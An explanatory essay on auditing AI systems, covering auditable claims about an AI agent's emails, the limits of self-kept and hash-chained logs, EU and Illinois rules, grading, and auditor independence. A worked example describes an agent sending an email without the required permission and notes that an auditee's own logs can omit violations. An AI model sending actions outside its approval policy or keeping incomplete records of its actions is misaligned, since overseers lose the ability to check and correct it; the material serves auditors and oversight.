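Even good records don't help if the auditee's claim is too vague to check against them. According to Zhao, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

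In Zhao's worked example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" sent by its AI agent. The records are constructed for teaching, and Zhao did not run an agent. The firm's policy, version 3 of "P-7", covers external emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash. The auditable claim is that every such email in March 2026 met this policy.

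The claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it would be true even if a person approved several documents for one recipient at once. Even if the auditor found the claim supported, the firm couldn't truthfully advertise that a person approves every external email.

Three systems write the records: the agent, a server that issues permissions, and a gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

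| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| B | For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the permission seconds earlier | This email met the policy, but the claim also depends on the others |
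| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log has no matching permission | This email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost that hour of the server's log while moving its storage | This email is undecidable |
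| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

State C matters most for the verdict, because a single violation contradicts a claim about every email. The claim still fails despite the confirmation in the chat window, because the policy requires a permission from the server, which the agent does not control. Even a valid permission would show only that someone using the employee's account approved the email, not that the employee had read the attachment or understood who would receive it.

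The verdict in state C also depends on the server's log being complete. In state D, the log has a gap at the relevant time, and Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be an error because the missing entries may have included the permission.

This is fair to the firm but could reward careless record-keeping, since a firm that loses its logs cannot be caught in a violation. Zhao suggests reporting the lost log as a separate finding. An auditor can go further and include a criterion that the firm must keep the log for a stated period. A firm that loses the log during that period then fails the criterion, whatever the missing hour contained.

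### Why an auditee's own records cannot prove full compliance

Zhao also proves that an auditor cannot establish full compliance from the auditee's records alone if the auditee could have left out a violation. Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, both sent with approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval that the log omits. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

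If only the auditee records approvals, the log could look the same whether or not a person approved anything.

A practising auditor might object that a rule that is never wrong is too much to ask. Accountants do not expect conclusive evidence, and Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and materiality, which accountants use to decide how much evidence is enough. The objection is reasonable if the proof is treated as a ban on using the auditee's logs. An auditor could send 30 trial emails through the agent by different routes and, if all 30 appear in the log, conclude that the logging probably works. But this would not show that the logging was switched on throughout March, so the auditor should not report that "every" email met the policy.

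### Authentic but incomplete logs

Companies often answer doubts about their records by offering signed or "tamper-proof" logs. These logs typically use a hash chain, in which the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the entries.

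Neither technique reveals an event that the software never logged. Similarly, a gap in numbered till receipts reveals that one was torn out, but not that the cashier failed to ring up a sale. In state E, the agent's log was authentic, and every entry may have been true, but it didn't account for the fourth email. Someone who controls the whole log can also edit an entry and recalculate every later hash without detection, unless another party has a copy of the latest hash from before the edit to compare.

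Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, report that an agent system's protected log of its own activity exposed none of 28 deliberately introduced faults, while a log kept outside the system exposed all 28. They also found that none of sixteen software frameworks for running agents kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A log described as having "integrity" may still be incomplete, because the term has more than one meaning. On Nian and colleagues' scale, a signed log reaches the highest level of integrity even if half the events are missing. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, instead defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A vendor could therefore claim integrity in one sense and let a customer assume the other. The auditor should ask what the vendor did to establish that the log is complete.

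The usual way to test whether a log is complete is to match it against a record that someone else wrote and look for entries missing from either one. Suppose the hiring tool's log lists 9,970 rejections, and the employer's email system sent 10,000 rejection notices. The totals differ by only 30, but when the auditor matches the entries one by one, there are 70 discrepancies, because 50 notices have no log entry and 20 log entries have no notice. The 50 may be applicants whom recruiters rejected without the tool, or they may show that the log is incomplete. The 20 may be applicants whom nobody told about the rejection.

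How independent the other record needs to be depends on who is being audited. Zhao treats the email gateway as independent because a different team runs it. That makes sense in an audit of the team responsible for the agent, but in an audit of the whole firm, both teams belong to the auditee. The auditor would then do better with records from outside the firm, such as an email provider's delivery records or the model supplier's bills. For the hiring tool, the auditor could also ask 50 rejected applicants for the notices they received.

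### Article 12 and the draft logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. Under the amended timetable, this duty will apply to new hiring tools from December 2027.

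Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises them: the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no similar list for hiring tools, so it doesn't expressly require the log to name the recruiter who reviewed a rejection. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim either.

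Two standards are meant to fill in the details. As Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical approach internationally, and the CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, fits it to EU law. Once the EU formally cites the European standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. In late September 2026, Zhao found ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 still awaiting approval.

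The late 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 sorts the events that should trigger logging into three groups: operation (such as software errors and unusual inputs), automated monitoring (such as signs of bias or declining performance), and human oversight. It also sets requirements for storing logs and giving outsiders access to them. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down. An auditor should therefore expect some gaps in the logs from a new system's first months, and check whether anyone reviewed and filled them.

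The CEN draft lets the provider decide how much traceability is appropriate for the system's purpose. If the provider has identified a hazard that could cause irreversible harm, it must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. An auditor can ask the provider why it chose its level of traceability, since someone should be accountable for that decision.

The draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't occur, so a provider could design the log to record that a recruiter skipped a required review. An auditor would find that record much more easily than a missing entry. However, the draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without recording who chose the cut-off score, or why.

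Standards for agents have a related gap. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log include the action the agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields could not check the firm's claim about its March emails. A buyer should therefore compare the log's fields with the claims it wants to check, even if the vendor says the log follows a standard.

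### The privacy cost of logging

Most log fields that would help an auditor also reveal something about a person. A full log of the hiring tool would include applicants' work histories and perhaps disabilities they disclosed when asking for an adjustment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the EU data protection principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. They mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible remedies, but do not establish which would leave the records good enough for an audit.

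Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about a message instead of its text where possible, and recording who reads the log. To check Zhao's email policy, for example, an auditor needs the sender, the recipient, the time, the attachment's hash and the permission, but not the email's text. Without the text, however, the auditor cannot tell whether the email disclosed anything confidential.

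Hashes also protect some kinds of information better than others. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash, but anyone with a list of applicants' email addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the log, so replacing names and addresses with plain hashes does not make the log anonymous.

Deleting logs early protects applicants from leaks but can leave them without evidence. If the employer deletes its logs after six months, an applicant who complains in the seventh month can no longer find out which version of the tool rejected them. It seems sensible to keep the logs until the deadline for complaints has passed, and to suspend deletion for any applicant who complains. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, outsiders who receive logs must be able to guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when no longer needed, a requirement that would also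 cover the auditor.

Logs also reveal how individual employees work. The time a recruiter spends on each application can show whether human oversight is real, but a manager could use the same figures to rank recruiters by speed, which would encourage the hasty approvals the auditor is trying to detect. An auditor can request review times with code numbers instead of names, and ask for a recruiter's identity only if the times suggest that the recruiter approved applications without reading them.

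## Grading, reporting and acting on the result

After checking the documents and logs, the auditor has to grade each criterion and report the grades to people who can act on them. A poor report can leave those people unable to act, even when the evidence is good. For example, a regulator who receives only an overall percentage cannot tell what to order the employer to fix.

### Choosing the grades

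A pass-or-fail grade is easy to act on and suits a criterion with a clear dividing line, such as whether a manager approved the cut-off score before the employer first used it.

An ordered scale, like the German scheme's, suits matters of degree, such as how well a design record explains the reasons for the design. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", as an alternative to pass or fail. Each extra grade adds a boundary that auditors can disagree about, so the auditor should describe in advance what separates "good" from "very good".

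Auditors need a separate grade for "cannot be determined", like Zhao's "undecidable". Suppose the hiring tool meets 44 of 56 criteria and fails six, and the auditor cannot decide the other six because the vendor withheld its records. The tool has met 79% of all criteria, but 88% of those the auditor could decide. If a report gave only the second figure, a vendor that expected to fail could improve its result by refusing access. The report should therefore give the number of criteria in each grade, including any that did not apply.

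### The system card, and why it has no total

Gursoy and Kakadiaris present audit results on a "system card", a scorecard in the form of a chart. Some AI developers use the same name for reports on their own models, but here an auditor fills in the card. The chart has four concentric circles, one for each column of the benchmark, with development at the centre and assurance at the edge. Each circle has quarters for data, model, code and the whole system. Each criterion has its own arc, coloured from red for the worst grade to green for the best.

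The chart lets a reader quickly see where the failures cluster, but the arc lengths can mislead. If the criteria in each quarter share the space equally, developer certification has an arc of 45 degrees because it is one of two assurance criteria for code, while human oversight has an arc of 15 degrees because it is one of six mitigation criteria for the system. A reader may notice the long green arc for certification before the short red one for oversight, so the auditor should also list the failed criteria in words.

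Gursoy and Kakadiaris do not add up the grades. They argue that it isn't feasible to reduce them to a single score, or to one pass or fail, without considering the system's social and legal context. A simple example supports them. Suppose one hiring tool meets 50 of the 56 criteria, or 89%, and fails these six:

- human oversight
- remedies for harm
- the feedback mechanism
- operational record keeping
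- design transparency for the model
- design transparency for the code.

A wrongly rejected applicant would have nobody to complain to, and an investigator would struggle to find out who had decided what. A second tool might instead fail on its data dictionary, label quality, testing cards, code documentation, code review and developer certification. It would also score 89%, but applicants could still challenge its decisions.

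Weighting the criteria would help only a little. If each of the 11 criteria that concern accountability itself counted three times, the first tool would score 77% and the second 92%. But 77% still sounds respectable, and someone would have to justify the weights.

Lam and colleagues do want an overall result, followed by a certificate. This is compatible with Gursoy and Kakadiaris's position because Lam and colleagues take their criteria from a single law, which supplies the legal context. A system must meet all the criteria to comply, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. In a broader audit, the auditor can apply the same rule by choosing a short list of essential criteria in advance and failing the system if it misses any.

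### Checking whether two auditors agree

Before anyone relies on the grades, a second auditor should grade at least some of the criteria independently. Suppose two auditors grade all 56 as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| First auditor fails | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 14 | 56 |

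They agree on 44 criteria, or 79%. But each auditor passes 75% of the criteria, so they would often agree even if they handed out the same number of passes at random. Both would pass a criterion 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both would fail it 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), which gives 62.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.786 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.43

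Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.43 is usually considered moderate. The auditors agree much less about failures than about passes. The first auditor reports 14 failures, and the second confirms only eight of them. The employer could reasonably ask why it should pay to fix the other six.

The direction of the disagreements can help explain them. Here they split evenly, so neither auditor is stricter overall, and the cause may be vague wording or a document that one auditor missed. If the first auditor had passed all 12 disputed criteria, kappa would be almost the same (0.46), but the second auditor would be stricter. The two could then grade some sample files together to agree on a standard.

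Legal experts also disagree when they judge compliance from documents. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including hiring tools. Each excerpt concerned one article of the EU AI Act, such as the one on logging or the one on human oversight. Three legal experts from a team of six read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management for a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5.

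Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who tended to rate low and one who tended to rate high. Excluding their ratings raises alpha to 0.786. This suggests that training auditors on shared examples could help, because a consistent difference in strictness is easier to correct than random disagreement.

The experts gave the middle rating, 3, in 65 of 360 cases. On a scale of probability, a 3 could mean that the evidence was mixed or that the excerpt left out something essential. A separate "cannot be determined" grade would avoid this ambiguity.

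The study is an imperfect guide to real audits because some of the experts were law students and none could question staff or open a log. Auditors who can do both may settle more of their disagreements, although real files are longer and less tidy than the excerpts.

Marino and colleagues also tested AI models as graders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was lenient, rating 54% of excerpts above the median and less than 2% below it. Both models are now old. An auditor could use a newer model as a cheap second reader, after checking it for leniency on files that people have already graded.

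Using a second human auditor is expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. Few clients will pay for that twice, so it makes sense for the second auditor to grade only the essential criteria and a random sample of the rest.

### What the report must contain

Lam and colleagues want every audit report to be at least partly public and to state whether the system met each criterion, the final outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of the audit. Its "audit card" is a checklist of six features to report: who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

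A report on the hiring tool could combine the two lists:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The employer's use of versions 3.2 and 3.4 in 2026, but not the vendor's training data |
| Criteria | The full text of all 30, with the source of each and the date the auditor settled the wording |
| Findings | A grade for each criterion, with the evidence for it |
| Access and resources | Two auditors worked for 15 days with the full review log. The vendor refused to share its source code |
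| Assurance level | Reasonable for the employer's records, limited for the vendor's claims |
| Conflicts of interest | The employer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee. The auditor's firm sells it nothing else |
| Review | A second auditor regraded ten criteria and disagreed about one |
| Expiry | The findings lapse if the employer changes the cut-off score or installs a new version |

"Reasonable" and "limited" are accountants' terms for levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and lets the auditor state that the employer met the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader could confuse the two, so the report should explain the difference next to the opinion.

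Existing reports often leave out the circumstances in which the evaluation was done. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, and scored how fully each report described each feature on a scale from 0 to 2. A report that nobody had reviewed could therefore get full marks for that feature by disclosing this and explaining why. The average score was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators examined and 0.15 for describing how they were chosen and paid. Seven reports described the evaluators' access and resources, and none stated what would make its results out of date.

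Many of these reports came from the developers, so readers could guess who had paid for the work. The lack of information about access is harder to excuse, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence after two days of testing than after two months.

The people Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought other evaluators used the reports more than policymakers did, partly because policymakers have little time and technical knowledge. An auditor writing for a regulator should therefore list the failed criteria on the first page, along with a deadline for each and the name of someone who can fix it.

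The recommendations should also match the likely size of the problem. Suppose the employer rejected 4,000 people on the tool's recommendation in a year, and recruiters failed to review three of the 60 rejections in the auditor's random sample. The best estimate is that recruiters skipped about 200 reviews that year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 560. Even if the employer offers to reconsider the three applicants in the sample, the auditor should recommend searching the whole log and offering a new review to everyone affected.

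Lam and colleagues would let the auditee read the report before publication, but only to correct factual errors or significant omissions. An auditor can discourage bargaining over grades by keeping the first draft and recording the reason for each change.

### Illinois SB 315

Laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU mostly require developers to assess and report on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move towards independent verification. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act concerns catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, and would not apply to an ordinary hiring tool.

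*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, summarises the law's requirements. The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each year from 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls (the procedures it uses to ensure compliance). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models.

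The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also has provisions on access.

Some of the law's duties are nearly ready to use as criteria. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the date of the report with internal messages about the incident.

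Other duties depend on what the developer has promised. The developer must publish and follow a framework in which it sets its own safeguards and its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A careless developer could therefore comply fully by adopting a lax framework, while a cautious one might breach its own strict framework. The auditor can usefully point out weak thresholds in the recommendations, even if the developer kept to them.

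The word "substantially" also leaves much to the auditor's judgement. Suppose a developer reported nine incidents on time and the tenth a week late. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might disagree because the tenth incident was the only serious one. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but in 2024 Lam and colleagues found no agreed procedures for AI compliance audits. An auditor could make the result more predictable by defining "substantially" before seeing the evidence, and by publishing the definition.

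### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

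The companies later agreed on some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to put minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

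Under this order, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write them, it will later judge its own work. A company could avoid this by having someone else write the standards and publishing them before the audit starts.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria named | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on new models; report incidents on time; protect whistleblowers | Have controls, an internal team to check them and a board committee to oversee them |
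| Left to the auditor | What counts as substantial compliance; whether internal controls are adequate | How to test whether the controls work, and what result is good enough |
| Left to the company | The choice of auditor; thresholds and safeguards | The choice of auditor; the controls and their minimum standards |
| Who receives the findings | Two state authorities, and the public in redacted form | A committee of the company's board |
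| Penalty for ignoring it | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | None in law |

The Illinois law comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the attorney general is outside the company and can sue it. But the penalties are small. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. According to LegiScan, the law also creates no private right of action, so people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

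### Independence and who pays

Under both schemes, the company chooses its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Lam and colleagues mention possible safeguards, including a ban on auditors selling other services to their clients, legal liability for false assurance, and letting the government select the auditor.

The accord requires none of these. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is sound, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

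The most detailed proposal for such rules is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Its five conditions are for evaluators who work inside AI companies, but most would suit any auditor:

- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or give it other significant business, and payment never depends on the findings.
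- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions are time-limited and protect only specified interests, such as privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding.
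- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' sensitive data.

The letter does not forbid the company from paying the evaluator. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favorable report, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again, so secure funding is important. Some signatories work for Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms.

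Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it has engaged SecureBio and Accenture. Under the letter's first condition, a reader would need to know what other business Accenture, a large consultancy, does with Anthropic. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will provide meaningful oversight.

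The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

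The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of payment. A smoke reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about human oversight. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to try central funding for AI audits. SB 315 already gives Illinois a possible mechanism, since it lets the state charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The state could use a similar charge to pay auditors it assigned, although SB 315 leaves the hiring to developers.

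### Do audits lead to consequences?

Publicity alone sometimes leads companies to improve their systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

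The comparison suggests that naming the companies made a difference, though five companies are too few to rule out other explanations. The problem was also unusually easy to publicise and fix, because each company had one embarrassing number and could retrain its model. Outsiders could repeat the test without permission, whereas they cannot easily check whether an employer has kept a promise to improve how it handles complaints.

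Other audits have achieved less. Birhane and colleagues found that only some of the AI audits they surveyed led to the accountability the auditors wanted. New York's hiring law had fines, but weak enforcement gave employers little reason to fear them. The factories in Gujarat, by contrast, answered to a regulator that could close them. Nobody can yet judge the accord or SB 315, whose first audits are more than a year away.

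An auditor cannot impose consequences but can make them more likely. Before work starts, the auditor and the client can agree on who will receive the report, who must respond to it and by what date. For the hiring tool, the contract could also require the auditor to return after six months, regrade every failed criterion and publish the new grades beside the old ones.
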